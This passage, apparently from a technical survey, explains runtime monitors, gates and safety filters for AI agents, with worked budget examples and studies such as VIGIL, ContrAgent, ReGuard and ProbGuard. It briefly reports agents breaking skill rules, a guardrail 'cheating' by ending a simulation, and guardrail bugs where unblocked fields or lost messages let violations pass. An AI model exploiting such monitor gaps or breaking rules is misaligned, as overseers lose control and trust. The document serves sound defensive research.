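For such rules, proving containment depends on recognizing a forbidden next step at runtime, so proof and detection overlap. The condition about one action at a time excludes cases like the two simultaneous purchases in the budget example.

Ferrando also separates attempts from effects. If a monitor recorded the blocked upload in step 5 as a violation and refused every action after a violation, it would stop the agent from doing harmless work. Resetting the automaton to "clean" would be worse, because the agent has still read the salary file. The monitor should stay in "exposed" and judge the next action from that state.

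### Gates for AI agents in 2026

*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate for agent *skills*, which are packages of instructions, scripts and tools that software vendors publish along with rules in ordinary language. VIGIL records each tool call's action, its arguments, whether it succeeded and part of its output. A language model translates the skill's rules into statements in a small formal language, such as "A only after B", which can also require A and B to concern the same file. A solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together, then checks the recorded calls and the pending call against each statement.

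In one recorded run, an agent was picking out moving objects in dashcam video. It estimated the camera's motion and used the estimate without first validating it, as the rules required it to do. Each call was acceptable by itself, and the final output passed its format check. VIGIL identified the step that used the unvalidated estimate.

Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 recorded runs. It caught 69 of the 72 that contained a violation and wrongly flagged 8 of the 80 harmless ones. Two earlier systems, AgentSpec and Progent, judge one pending action at a time. AgentSpec caught 34 violations and flagged 12 harmless runs, while Progent caught 40 and flagged 47. A language model that read the whole trace flagged only 5 harmless runs but caught 48 violations. On two other benchmarks, where most violations are visible in a single call, VIGIL was hardly better than its strongest competitor.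 Its advantage therefore seems to come mainly from its memory of earlier steps.

The solver's answers are exact, so VIGIL's errors arise before the solver starts. In one missed violation, the agent ran a script that created an archive and deleted the original file without the integrity check that the rules required in between. Both actions happened inside the script and never appeared as tool calls. In one false alarm, the language model had dropped the word "bulk" when translating a rule about bulk calendar changes, so VIGIL flagged the agent for moving a single appointment. These errors came from incomplete mediation and a faulty specification, which are also the two weak points of proofs about agent software.

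VIGIL also raised 44 alerts in 216 runs of skills published by companies and open-source projects, and Li and colleagues confirmed 34 of the alerts as violations. One skill from the software company Databricks tells the agent to stop if its command-line tool is out of date. The agent continued even though its version check had not confirmed a suitable version.

Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, tested their gate, ContrAgent, on agents as they ran. A contract pairs an assumption about the agent's surroundings, such as "the approval service gives correct answers", with a guarantee that the agent must meet if the assumption holds. ContrAgent turns both into automata like the one for uploads, with counters for amounts and numbers of calls. Two of the three authors work at Sponsio Labs, whose software was the starting point for ContrAgent.

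The test covered seven areas of customer service, with 40 tasks in each. The written procedures allowed some tasks and forbade others. The agents used Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Method | Allowed tasks completed | Forbidden tasks correctly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No procedures given | 91% | 32% |
| Procedures included in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

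With a weaker model, the share of forbidden tasks that agents avoided by following the prompt fell from 94% to 45%, while ContrAgent's figure stayed at 98%, as expected of a gate whose verdict doesn't depend on the model. The agents completed fewer allowed tasks, because a gate can't make an agent more capable.

The same contracts did much worse on recordings, catching about 75% of 5,435 unsafe runs. Xiao and colleagues checked whether ContrAgent had misread the tool calls, and found that correcting the most influential reading raised the share by only 0.3 percentage points. The contracts did not cover the remaining violations. The 98% figure therefore shows how well the gate worked on one set of tasks with two related models, but is a poor guide to how complete the contracts are.

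ContrAgent treats liveness rules differently from other rules. For example, a duty to send a confirmation after each refund stays pending during the session, because no trace of an unfinished session can show that it was violated. At the end of the session, ContrAgent reminds the agent of every open duty and records a failure if the agent doesn't act. The reminder may help, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will act.

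A single monitor often lacks the information to enforce every rule. Ferrando combined two monitors in a test with an agent that repairs computer systems and sends reports about them. One monitor tracked the order of events, such as whether an approval and a recent backup preceded a repair, but did not receive the text of the reports. The other read each report and its destination but had no record of earlier steps. Scripts, rather than a language model, produced 34 requests, of which 6 were unsafe. All 6 went through without monitors, 2 went through with either monitor alone, and none went through with both. The monitors blocked none of the 28 safe requests. The test is too small and artificial to estimate a safety rate, but it illustrates Schneider's point that monitors that can halt a run enforce all their policies when used together.

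### Missing and noisy observations

All of these results depend on what information reaches the monitor. Ferrando states that if two histories look identical to the monitor but require different answers, no monitor with that view can be right about both. In a further test, the agent obtained approval to report on one incident and then tried to report on another. The monitor blocked the second report when its records included the incident number and let it through when they did not.

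Waiting for more observations doesn't always help a monitor detect a fault. Bollig describes a system in which runs with a hidden fault and runs without one produce the same observations forever. In another of his examples, the fault always becomes visible eventually, but there is no upper limit on how long that takes.

Missing reports create a similar problem when several agents act independently. Suppose two agents share the budget of 100 and report their purchases to a central monitor. One has spent 58, and the reports from the other add up to 38, for a total of 96. If a report of another 5 units was lost, the true total is 101, but the monitor receives the same messages as if that purchase had never happened.

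Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues (2026) turned this observation into a theorem in *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence*. If the evidence comes from several places and an attacker can suppress messages, no monitor can guarantee answers that are always on time, definite and correct. A monitor that has to meet deadlines and avoid errors must sometimes answer "unknown". A gate with complete mediation avoids this problem, because no purchase is paid for unless the request reaches the gate.

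Their remedy is for each agent to number its messages and regularly report the latest number. A gap in the numbers reveals a lost message, and prolonged silence changes the verdict to "unknown". They tested this on a swarm of four robots in which nine violations occurred. Separate monitors on each robot wrongly reported no violation in all nine cases, because each had only part of the information. A central monitor that ignored missing messages made the same error in three cases, and the new protocol made it in none.

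In a related test, the protocol answered "unknown" in 26 of 69 checks. Leaving out the regular reports reduced data traffic by less than 7% and led to 25 false all-clears in 72 checks. Frequent "unknown" answers are a problem, since somebody has to decide what the system does in the meantime, but a false all-clear is worse because it gives people a reason to stop looking for danger.

Messages can also arrive damaged, repeated or in the wrong order. Ferguson and colleagues, who mention that messages from NASA's Mars Science Laboratory sometimes arrive out of sequence, study which rules are immune to which kinds of noise. A repeated message doesn't affect the office upload rule, but swapping "upload" and "read secret file" can make a permitted run look like a violation. The order of purchases doesn't matter for the budget rule, but a purchase message that arrives twice makes the total too high.

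Faults in the software around a gate can also keep evidence from reaching it. *Monitor-Validity Failures* (Liao, 2026) documents 18 such faults in 11 groups of projects that provide frameworks and safety tools for AI applications. In NeMo Guardrails, a detector correctly flagged forbidden text, but no code connected that result to the decision to block, so the text went through. In another type of fault, a guardrail inspects the "messages" field and misses text that a different kind of request carries in a field called "input".

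Liao confirmed each fault by placing a known marker only in the affected part of the data and running the software versions from just before and just after the repair. The older version missed the marker, and the newer one handled it correctly. In 14 of the 18 cases, the fault affected enforcement, such as blocking an output or interrupting a tool call. In the other four, it affected evaluation or record-keeping.

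Liao selected cases that were easy to reproduce, so they don't show how common such faults are. They also don't show that an update broke a working monitor, because Liao compared each faulty version only with its repair. But eight of the faults involved newly supported kinds of data that an existing policy should have covered, so new features can evidently open such gaps. Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal them, since the faulty versions passed in all five cases where Liao also tested normal functions. Liao therefore recommends running marker tests whenever the surrounding framework changes.

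## When is a failure impending, and when is it too late to prevent?

To prevent a violation, a monitor has to detect an *impending failure*, a situation in which the system will become unsafe without intervention. It has to do so while intervention can still work, and the last chance to intervene can come well before the system breaks any rule.

### Secure states that are already too late

Suppose the office has a subscription that charges 10 units to the agent's budget on the last day of each month, and nobody can cancel it. If the agent has spent 95 units by the 20th, the state is secure, because the total is below 100. But on the last day the total will reach at least 105, whatever the agent does.

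Totals above 100 are unsafe. Totals from 91 to 100 are secure until the charge arrives, but they lead to an unsafe state. Only totals up to 90 are *recoverable*, which means that some available course of action still avoids every unsafe state. An alarm at 95 would correctly predict the failure but come too late to prevent it, so the alarm has to sound while the system is still recoverable.

Whether a state is recoverable depends on what people can do about it. If the office can cancel the subscription until the 25th, a total of 95 is recoverable on the 20th but not on the 26th. A description of the state therefore has to include the date and the cancellation terms.

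A gate, like an alarm, can act too late. If payment software checks only whether the new total is at most 100, the agent can spend all 100 units before the subscription charge arrives. The software needs to check whether the next state is recoverable, which here means keeping 10 units in reserve. The original budget example had no such charge, and the gate could always refuse a purchase, so every secure state was recoverable.

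Rules about sequences can also become impossible to satisfy together before the agent breaks any of them. Suppose the agent must upload the monthly order form and must never upload anything after reading a secret file. If it reads a secret file before uploading the form, it has broken neither rule but can no longer obey both. Separate monitors for the two rules would each return "undecided". *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (2026) judges the run so far against the whole specification, so the run counts as a failure as soon as the agent reads the file.

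### How early an alarm has to sound

Now suppose there is no subscription and no gate. A monitor reads the total after each purchase, and the agent can make four more purchases after the alarm before the card freezes. Each purchase costs at most 5 units.

An alarm that sounds only when the total exceeds 80 can come too late. If the total is exactly 80, there is no alarm. The next purchase can bring it to 85, which sets off the alarm, and four more purchases can then add 20 units, bringing it to 105.

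The calculation left out the purchase that triggers the alarm. The monitor detects that purchase only after it has happened, so the designers have to allow for five purchases instead of four. The alarm must sound whenever the total exceeds 100 − 5 × (4 + 1) = 75. From 75, the next purchase raises the total to at most 80, and the four after the alarm raise it to at most 100. With a threshold of 76, the total could reach 101. In general, if the limit is B, each step adds at most c, and d more steps run after the alarm, the alarm must sound whenever the total exceeds B − c(d + 1).

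This margin can stop an agent that would have stayed within its limit. An agent at 76 units, for example, may have only one 3-unit purchase left to make. The slower the card freezes after an alarm, the lower the threshold must be. If it freezes instantly, the threshold is 95. If 19 purchases can follow the alarm, the threshold falls to 0 and the alarm has to sound at the first purchase. If 20 can follow, even that is too late, because the agent could spend 105 units before the card freezes.

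A gate needs neither the margin nor the 5-unit cap, because it checks the actual price beforehand instead of assuming the worst case. It can safely let the total reach exactly 100.

An alarm needs such a cap. If a single purchase can cost any amount, the agent's total can go from 0 to 101 in one step, so no threshold is low enough to give warning. The size of each purchase must first be limited, and whatever enforces that limit is itself a gate. Many actions of AI agents have no natural size limit, since one command can delete an entire database. Response times are also usually measured in seconds rather than steps, so designers need to measure the response time and limit how fast the agent can act.

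### The safety value of a state

Control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with how to steer machines, has a general form of this calculation. It starts with a *margin function*, which measures the distance to failure and is negative in unsafe states. For the spending agent, the margin is 100 minus the total.

The margin describes only the present. The *safety value* also covers the future, and Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, apply it to AI agents. In slightly simplified notation, it is

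V(z) = max over policies of (min over all future times of the margin),

where z is the state as the agent represents it and a policy is a rule for choosing actions. For each policy, one finds the closest the system ever comes to failure, and V is the result under the best policy. The recoverable states are those with V of at least 0. Control theorists call them the *maximal safe set*.

In the alarm example, the best policy is to sound the alarm at once, and the worst case is four more purchases of 5 units each. V is therefore 80 minus the total.

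| Total spent | Margin | Safety value V | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 30 | 10 | Recoverable, and still recoverable after one more purchase |
| 78 | 22 | 2 | Recoverable, but the alarm has to sound now |
| 90 | 10 | −10 | Secure, but too late to guarantee safety |
| 103 | −3 | −23 | Unsafe |

At 90, the agent may still stay within the budget if its last purchases happen to be small, but the monitor cannot ensure this. When the designers don't control part of the system, "recoverable" has to mean that the intervention works whatever that part does.

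Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, give an equation for calculating V one step at a time. The value of a state is the smaller of its present margin and the best value the system can reach with its next step. They illustrate the result with a small vehicle on a race track. The recoverable region shrinks away from the edges of the track as speed increases, because a faster vehicle needs more room to stop or turn.

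That vehicle's state consists of five variables: two for position and one each for direction, speed and rate of turn. A computer can solve the equation numerically on a grid of such states. Systems with many more variables require learned approximations, and nobody has a complete list of the variables for an office agent.

### Safety filters

A *safety filter* uses this kind of calculation to supervise another controller. It has a monitor that checks whether a proposed action preserves safety, a fallback that can keep the system safe, and a rule for intervening. The simplest rule lets the ordinary controller act until its next action would take the system out of the recoverable states, and then switches to the fallback.

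The guarantee comes from the same induction as the budget proof, with the invariant that the fallback would still work from the current state. Designers who can't calculate V exactly can therefore choose any fallback and predict what would happen if it took over. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) notes that this works even with a poor fallback, as long as the monitor correctly predicts whether the fallback will succeed. With a poor fallback, however, the filter has to intervene often and keep the system within a smaller set of states. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three designs by the set of states in which each doesn't override the ordinary controller.

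*Control barrier functions* restrict a system gradually instead of switching suddenly. Such a function h is zero at the edge of the safe set and positive inside it, and the filter limits how quickly h may fall, with a tighter limit closer to the edge. For the spending agent, h could be the remaining budget, with a rule that each purchase may use at most a fifth of it. At a total of 90 the agent could spend 2 units, and at 95 only 1. When the ordinary controller proposes an action that breaks the rule, the filter substitutes the closest action that obeys it. This suits steering angles better than purchases, which often can't be adjusted by small amounts. Wang and colleagues add that there is no general method for finding a valid function, and that many valid ones are more restrictive than necessary.

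The *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, pairs a complicated controller that performs well with a simple one that engineers can verify. A decision module switches to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the system safe. For example, a language model might do the office shopping, with a short script that only reorders paper ready to take over. The guarantee depends on the script and the switch, so the language model can remain a black box. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists three requirements for safe switching: a well-founded recoverable region, enough lead time for delays in sensing and switching, and rules for giving control back. *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes* (Peterson, DeVore and colleagues, 2020) considers runtime protection as an alternative to the usual ways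 of assuring aircraft systems.

### A fighter jet that pulls itself up

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) shows what a filter can do under favorable conditions. The unsafe state, hitting the ground, is clear. The system also has a fallback, which is to roll the wings level and climb with a force of about five times gravity.

These accidents involve undamaged aircraft. A pilot may faint in a tight turn, lose track of which way is up, or fly into a canyon that is too narrow to turn in and too steep to climb out of. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* also includes cases in which a pilot in full control reaches a point where no later reaction can prevent the impact. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, crashes of this general kind account for 26% of F-16 losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

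Engineers tried warnings first. Amy Burns, who managed the program at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told Air Force Magazine that the F-16 had received six different warning systems without any change in its accident rate per flight hour. Unconscious pilots couldn't respond to the warnings, and other pilots ignored them or switched them off because they came too early and too often.

Auto GCAS takes control instead. It combines the aircraft's position with a digital terrain map and continuously calculates the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery maneuver began. When that path is about to meet the terrain, the system starts the maneuver. This is the filter described above, with a fixed fallback and a monitor that predicts whether the fallback would succeed.

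The calculation also needs a buffer for errors and delays. The FAA VAIL Project's *gcas details*, the documentation for a related collision avoidance design, bases the height of the buffer on uncertainty about the aircraft's position, the predicted maneuver and the terrain map. The buffer also includes the altitude the aircraft loses while the monitor calculates and communicates, which corresponds to the extra purchase in the budget calculation.

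Test flights showed that pilots don't want to get within about 1.5 seconds of hitting the ground. The developers designed the system to act later, when 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time remain. By then, a pilot could no longer recover without help, but a computer could. Because the fallback was fast and predictable, the system could wait long enough that almost every intervention was necessary.

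They also ranked their goals. As Shapiro explains in *Point of Recovery*, the system must first do no harm, then not interfere with the pilot, and only then prevent collisions. This order makes sense because the system can't prevent collisions if pilots turn it off. "Do no harm" also limits the fallback maneuver. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) notes that the maneuver must not injure the pilot, damage the airframe or send the aircraft out of control.

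The system performed 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 test flights without a failure, and it entered service in 2014. Shapiro describes a student who fainted in a turn at more than eight times the force of gravity. His jet fell from over 3 miles to under 4,400 feet within seconds, then rolled upright and climbed with less than four seconds left before impact. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (December 2026) reported that the system had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The figures came from the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, who was announcing a sale to Israel's air force.

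A comparison with earlier systems is better evidence than a manufacturer's list of rescues, which doesn't show how often the system failed or how many pilots would have recovered anyway. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, conclude that automatic recovery significantly reduced ground collisions in military fighters, where manual systems had not reduced them enough. They also describe a version for small civilian aircraft that caused few unnecessary interventions in 53 test flights, but those flights totaled 61 hours, which is too few to estimate the rate of rare failures.

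The system still depends on its inputs and on the fallback being safe. After an F-16V crashed off Taiwan in January 2026 without Auto GCAS on board, a former instructor pointed out in NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) that the system could not have acted if the mission computer that supplies its data had failed. Pulling up to avoid the ground could also cause a collision with another aircraft, so Burns's team worked on combining the system with one for midair collisions, which can choose among nine maneuvers. A heavily loaded transport plane may be unable to climb over a mountain and may need to turn away instead.

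### *From Refusal to Recovery*

Pandya and colleagues tried to build a safety filter for language-model agents. Most guardrails for language models classify a proposed output and block it if it looks unsafe, but don't supply a safe alternative. Their filter, ReGuard, is a small language model with about a billion parameters (Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct) that serves as both monitor and fallback. It estimates the lowest margin that will follow if the agent takes a given action and ReGuard then tries to avoid failure. If the estimate for the agent's proposed action is negative, ReGuard replaces it with the action that has the highest estimate.

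The model learned by trial and error in a simulator, a method called reinforcement learning. After each action, the simulator calculated the actual distance to failure, and the model adjusted its estimate using a version of Wang and colleagues' step-by-step equation. This version gives slightly less weight to the distant future, because standard learning methods may not converge without discounting. Training took 66 to 150 hours on one graphics processor, depending on the setting.

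The first setting was a simulated car moving at constant speed past two round obstacles. The model read a text description of the scene and chose to steer left, right or straight ahead. The margin was the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. Pandya and colleagues first let each guardrail drive the car alone. One comparison model, "Privileged", received the exact state of the simulation instead of a description. Two "Myopic" models learned from judgments of single actions. One used Privileged's judgments, and the other used a language model's guesses about whether each action would prove safe.

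| Guardrail driving the car | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Myopic, judged by Privileged | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Myopic, judged by a language model | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal thinking | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

GPT-4o-mini and two open models with 70 and 72 billion parameters reached the goal in 22% to 23% of runs. None of the general models was trained for the task, and all are now old, so the comparison is a poor guide to current models. The gap between ReGuard and the second Myopic model is more informative because both started from the same small model. ReGuard, which learned from what actually happened, did much better than the Myopic model, which learned from another model's judgments.

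ReGuard's monitor was weaker than its driving. It approved 99% of the actions from which the fallback could recover, but flagged only 56% of those from which the fallback could not. It overestimated the fallback's ability to rescue the car, which is dangerous because the filter's guarantee depends on that prediction.

In another test, the guardrails supervised three Llama models of increasing size and intervened only when their monitors predicted failure. ReGuard's main competitor was a version of LlamaGuard, an existing guardrail, which Pandya and colleagues retrained to recognize whether the next action would cause a crash. It had the lowest failure rate, but its only response was to stop, and they note that it could "cheat" by ending the simulation just before impact, which no real car can do. It succeeded no more often than the unsupervised models. ReGuard had the highest success rate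 with all three models.

Giving LlamaGuard a better fallback hardly improved its success rate. The new fallback, the Myopic model, had reached the goal in 82% of runs when it drove the whole way. But LlamaGuard detected danger only one step before a crash, so the Myopic model took over when the car could no longer turn in time. This is the study's clearest evidence that designers have to develop a monitor and its fallback together.

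The second setting was an online shop. A cart held up to ten items, and the agent could remove at most five before checkout to bring the total under $50. An agent that wastes its removals on cheap items can no longer reach the target, so failure can become unavoidable long before checkout. ReGuard succeeded with 7 of 8 starting carts, as did GPT-4o without special training. Three smaller Llama models succeeded with 4 or 5. These results show that the method can work in a shop, but eight carts are too few to establish that it beats the alternatives.

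In the third setting, ReGuard advised a simulated human driver, played by another language model. ReGuard received the correct steering choice and only had to word the advice persuasively. One version of the driver had no particular personality, and the other followed advice only if it sounded urgent. When ReGuard advised at every step, the ordinary driver succeeded 84.9% of the time, compared with 82.4% with the untrained version of the same model. The stubborn driver succeeded 53.3% of the time, compared with 42.9%.

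When ReGuard gave advice only if it predicted danger, the ordinary driver's failure rate fell from 54.7% with no adviser to 25.4%, and the stubborn driver's fell from 67.8% to 57.1%. ReGuard intervened in 62% of steps for the ordinary driver and 72% for the stubborn one. Even correct advice could not prevent most of the stubborn driver's failures, because a fallback that works through a person depends on that person's willingness to follow it.

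Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a simulator that reliably shows which outcomes are unsafe, and that many areas of agent work lack one. Each guardrail also covers one fixed specification and isn't formally guaranteed to prevent failure. In all three settings, the designers could write the margin as a simple distance or sum of money. For fraud or sabotage, someone would have to supply such a measure or learn one from examples.

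### Why stopping is not always safe

Stopping is the default fallback for most software agents. It works for the spending agent because an agent that buys nothing can't exceed its budget. But the survey *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) observes that no response is safe in every situation. A robot that stops while balancing may fall over, and one that stops while supporting a load may drop it. The safest response may be a gradual transition that depends on the task.

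Other fallbacks can be dangerous too if they start in the wrong place. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) considers robots whose monitors detect that their usual estimates of the surroundings have become unreliable. A safe resting state might be an aircraft stationary on the ground, but a flying robot can't get there just by switching off its engines, because it needs somewhere to land. The method changes the robot's normal behavior so that a workable fallback is always available.

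Stopping software can cause similar problems. Suppose an agent is moving customer records to a new database and deletes each old record before writing the new one. If a monitor halts it between the two steps, a record is lost. The agent should write and check the new record before deleting the old one, so that stopping is harmless at any moment. Freezing the spending agent's card could also cause harm if the card pays for the office's burglar alarm. Designers have to arrange the work so that stopping is a good fallback.

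### Actions that nobody can undo

Rolling back the agent's work is a more ambitious fallback than stopping. *Revisable by Design* (2026) divides an agent's state into what the agent knows and what it has changed in the world. Software can always return to an earlier point by deleting part of the agent's context, the text that the language model works from, but it can't always reverse changes in the world. Reading a web page changes nothing, some changes can be reversed exactly, and others have no remedy or one that costs too much. Canceling an unshipped order may restore the budget completely, but emailing the salary file to a stranger can't be undone.

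Restoring only the agent's context or only its working environment creates new errors. If the agent forgets a step but the file it changed stays changed, it continues with incorrect information about the file. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restores both together from saved checkpoints while keeping a record of what went wrong. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) treats when to review, which point to return to, and what information to keep as separate decisions.

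Restoring a checkpoint doesn't undo what an agent has done in the outside world. Suppose the spending agent saves a checkpoint at a total of 85, orders a 10-unit chair, and then crashes. After the restart, the ledger shows 85, so the agent orders the chair a second time. The ledger now shows 95, but the office owes 105. A budget gate that relied on the restored ledger would have approved both orders, because its proof depended on the recorded total being correct.

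*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reviews several recent systems that address this problem. One of them, ACRFence, keeps a separate log of irreversible effects so that a restored agent doesn't repeat them by mistake. Attackers could otherwise exploit a restart to repeat a payment or revive an expired permission. This works only if someone has correctly identified which effects are irreversible. Another system, Planarian, saves local data and records a compensating action for each remote change, such as a cancellation for an order, but its rollback works only if those actions exist and succeed.

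*POLAR* (2026) works out the steps that would reverse a proposed tool call and presents them for inspection before anyone approves the call. The other systems it reviews let people audit a rollback only after it has run. An advance plan is useful even when it is empty, because the reviewer then knows before approving the call that it can't be reversed.

Few agent systems offer any of this. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) examined 435 works on agents that keep memory and other state over long periods, and found some form of rollback in 27 of them. The share rose from zero before 2025 to 9.5% in 2026. None of the works measured how often recovery succeeded after the agent's stored state became corrupted, or what resources it required.

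For a reversible action, an alarm can come after the action if there is still time to undo it. If a shop accepts cancellations for an hour, the monitor has an hour, minus the response time, to raise the alarm. When an irreversible action causes the harm by itself, the last recoverable state is the one before the action, so the system has to hold the action until something has checked it. An agent may need only an alarm for most of its work but still need a check before it makes payments, deletes data or sends messages to outsiders.

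## What do statistical predictions of failure guarantee?

The spending agent's alarm threshold of 75 is set for the worst case, in which every purchase after the alarm costs the full 5 units. An agent that mostly buys pens would often finish its work safely from 80, so many alarms would be unnecessary. Statistical monitors instead use data from past runs to estimate how likely the agent is to reach an unsafe state. Their designers still have to specify which states are unsafe.

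### Learning a Markov chain

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, describe a monitor of this kind. It works as follows:

1. Experts choose yes-or-no questions about the situation, such as "Is the stove on?" and "Is the agent in the kitchen?" The answers together form a symbolic state, which many real situations share.
2. The developers record runs of the agent, translate them into sequences of symbolic states and count how often each state follows each other state. In a household example, the agent turned on the stove in 31 of the 184 steps that began in the kitchen with the stove off, or about 17%.
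3. They add 1 to the count of every transition that is possible in principle, so that the model doesn't treat a rare transition as impossible just because nobody has observed it. This is called smoothing.
4. While the agent runs, the monitor calculates the probability that it will never reach an unsafe state from its current one.
5. If this probability is below a threshold, the monitor intervenes.

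The first three steps produce a *Markov chain*, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state.

A chain for the spending agent might have four states. "Low" means a total of up to 75, and "high" means 76 to 100. A run ends when the agent has either finished its work within the budget or overspent. Suppose past runs give these probabilities for each step, leaving out smoothing for now:

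| Current state | Low next | High next | Finished next | Overspent next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 70% | 10% | 20% | 0% |
| High | 0% | 40% | 50% | 10% |

Let h be the probability that the agent stays safe starting from the high state, and l the same probability starting from the low state. After one step from the high state, the agent is still there with probability 0.4 or has finished safely with probability 0.5. So h = 0.4h + 0.5, which gives h = 5/6, or about 83%. For the low state, l = 0.7l + 0.1h + 0.2, which gives about 94%. A monitor with a threshold of 90% intervenes as soon as the total passes 75, while one with a threshold of 80% never intervenes before the agent overspends.

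Smoothing matters most when the records contain no failures. Suppose that in 50 steps from the high state, the agent stayed there 20 times, finished 30 times and never overspent. The raw counts give an estimated risk of zero. Adding 1 to each count gives 21, 31 and 1, which raises the estimated risk of eventually overspending to 1 in 32, or about 3%.

### How much warning ProbGuard gave

The first test of ProbGuard used a simulator running Apollo, a self-driving system that combines neural networks with handwritten rules. The unsafe states were collisions and breaches of three traffic laws, such as failing to stop within 10 seconds at a yellow light. ProbGuard sounded an alarm before the violation in all seven scenarios, but the warning time varied widely.

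| Alarm if the probability of staying safe is below | Average warning, by scenario | Safe runs that set off an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.01 to 15.84 seconds | 0% |
| 50% | 0.01 to 23.02 seconds | 75% |
| 70% | 0.77 to 38.66 seconds | 100% |

The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, came at a threshold where every safe run also set off an alarm, so it is little evidence that the monitor can predict failure. At a 30% threshold there were no false alarms, but three of the seven warnings were shorter than a second. One was 0.01 seconds, less than the roughly 0.1 seconds ProbGuard takes to calculate a prediction in this setting.

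Wang, Poskitt and colleagues compared these results with REDriver, an earlier monitor that measures how far the car's readings are from a violation. At its strictest setting, REDriver gave more warning than ProbGuard did at its 30% threshold in three scenarios, the same in two and less in two. They reported false alarm rates only for ProbGuard, so it is hard to tell which monitor is better.

The second test used a household agent running on GPT-4o-mini in simulation. ProbGuard could either halt the agent or add a warning to its prompt. The warning included the rule the agent might break, the current state and the evidence for the prediction.

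| Intervention and threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Halt below 30% | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Halt below 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Halt below 70% | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Halt below 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn below 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Halting below 90% prevented most of the unsafe behavior, but about seven in eight runs ended with neither harm nor a finished task. Warnings did better than halting below 50% on both measures, although an agent trying to break the rule would presumably ignore them.

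### What "probably approximately correct" covers

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also prove a guarantee of a type known as "probably approximately correct", or PAC. Let p be the true probability of staying safe, and let q be the probability calculated from the learned chain. The guarantee is

Pr(|q − p| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ.

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance that the estimate is within 10 percentage points of the truth. This means that if the developers repeatedly collected new training runs and learned a new chain each time, at least 95% of the chains would be this accurate. An estimate of 83% for the spending agent would then normally mean the true value is between 73% and 93%, so the monitor's estimate could still be on the wrong side of a 90% threshold.

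The proof first shows that enough visits to each state make the individual transition probabilities accurate. It then limits how much small errors in those probabilities can affect the long-run prediction. This second part can be demanding. Suppose a car is estimated to have a 1 in 100,000 chance of crashing at each step and a 9 in 100,000 chance of completing its trip. Its predicted risk of eventually crashing is 10%. If the true chance of crashing is 2 in 100,000 per step, the eventual risk is about 18%, so an error of 1 in 100,000 per step puts the prediction off by 8 percentage points.

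Wang, Poskitt and colleagues calculate that the household models would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs for the guarantee to hold. For driving, the full guarantee is impractical. A weaker version needs 185 to 1,016 runs, but it assumes that transitions missing from the data never happen. In their tests they used only 30 runs per scenario or task, which they acknowledge is too few for the guarantee, so the results show how the method performed without it.

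Even with enough runs, the guarantee covers only errors in estimating the chain, not a poor choice of symbolic states. The spending chain treats totals of 76 and 99 as the same state, although the agent needs at least five more purchases to overspend from 76 and only one from 99. The 83% figure is an average over whatever mix of totals occurred in the training runs. If the questions leave out something more important, such as whether the agent's instructions came from a stranger, more data will make the average more precise without correcting for the omission.

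The guarantee also assumes that the training runs come from the same process as the runs the monitor will supervise. ProbGuard learns its chain before deployment and doesn't update it. A new language model, a price rise or a wave of fake invoices would change the true probabilities, but the guarantee would still refer to the old ones.

### Monitors that overestimate risk on purpose

For safety, underestimating a risk is usually worse than overestimating it. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) studies monitors that err toward overestimating risk. Their setting is harder than ProbGuard's because the monitor can't observe the state directly. For example, a plane about to land may have only noisy camera images of the vehicles near the runway.

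The benchmark for each monitor is an *ideal monitor*, which has the true probabilities but receives only the same observations. The ideal monitor reports the average risk over all the situations that could have produced those observations, so it can still be wrong about a particular landing. A *cautious monitor* never reports a lower risk than the ideal monitor does.

Skurka and colleagues build a cautious monitor by learning a range for each transition probability instead of a single number, and reporting the highest risk that these ranges allow. Suppose that in the spending chain, the chance of overspending from the high state is between 5% and 15% per step, and the chance of finishing is between 45% and 55%. The worst combination is 15% and 45%, which gives an eventual risk of 15/60, or 25%, instead of the 17% from the single estimates. The monitor is cautious if the true probabilities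 lie within the ranges. With more data, the ranges narrow and the monitor approaches the ideal one, provided the model has the same states as the real system.

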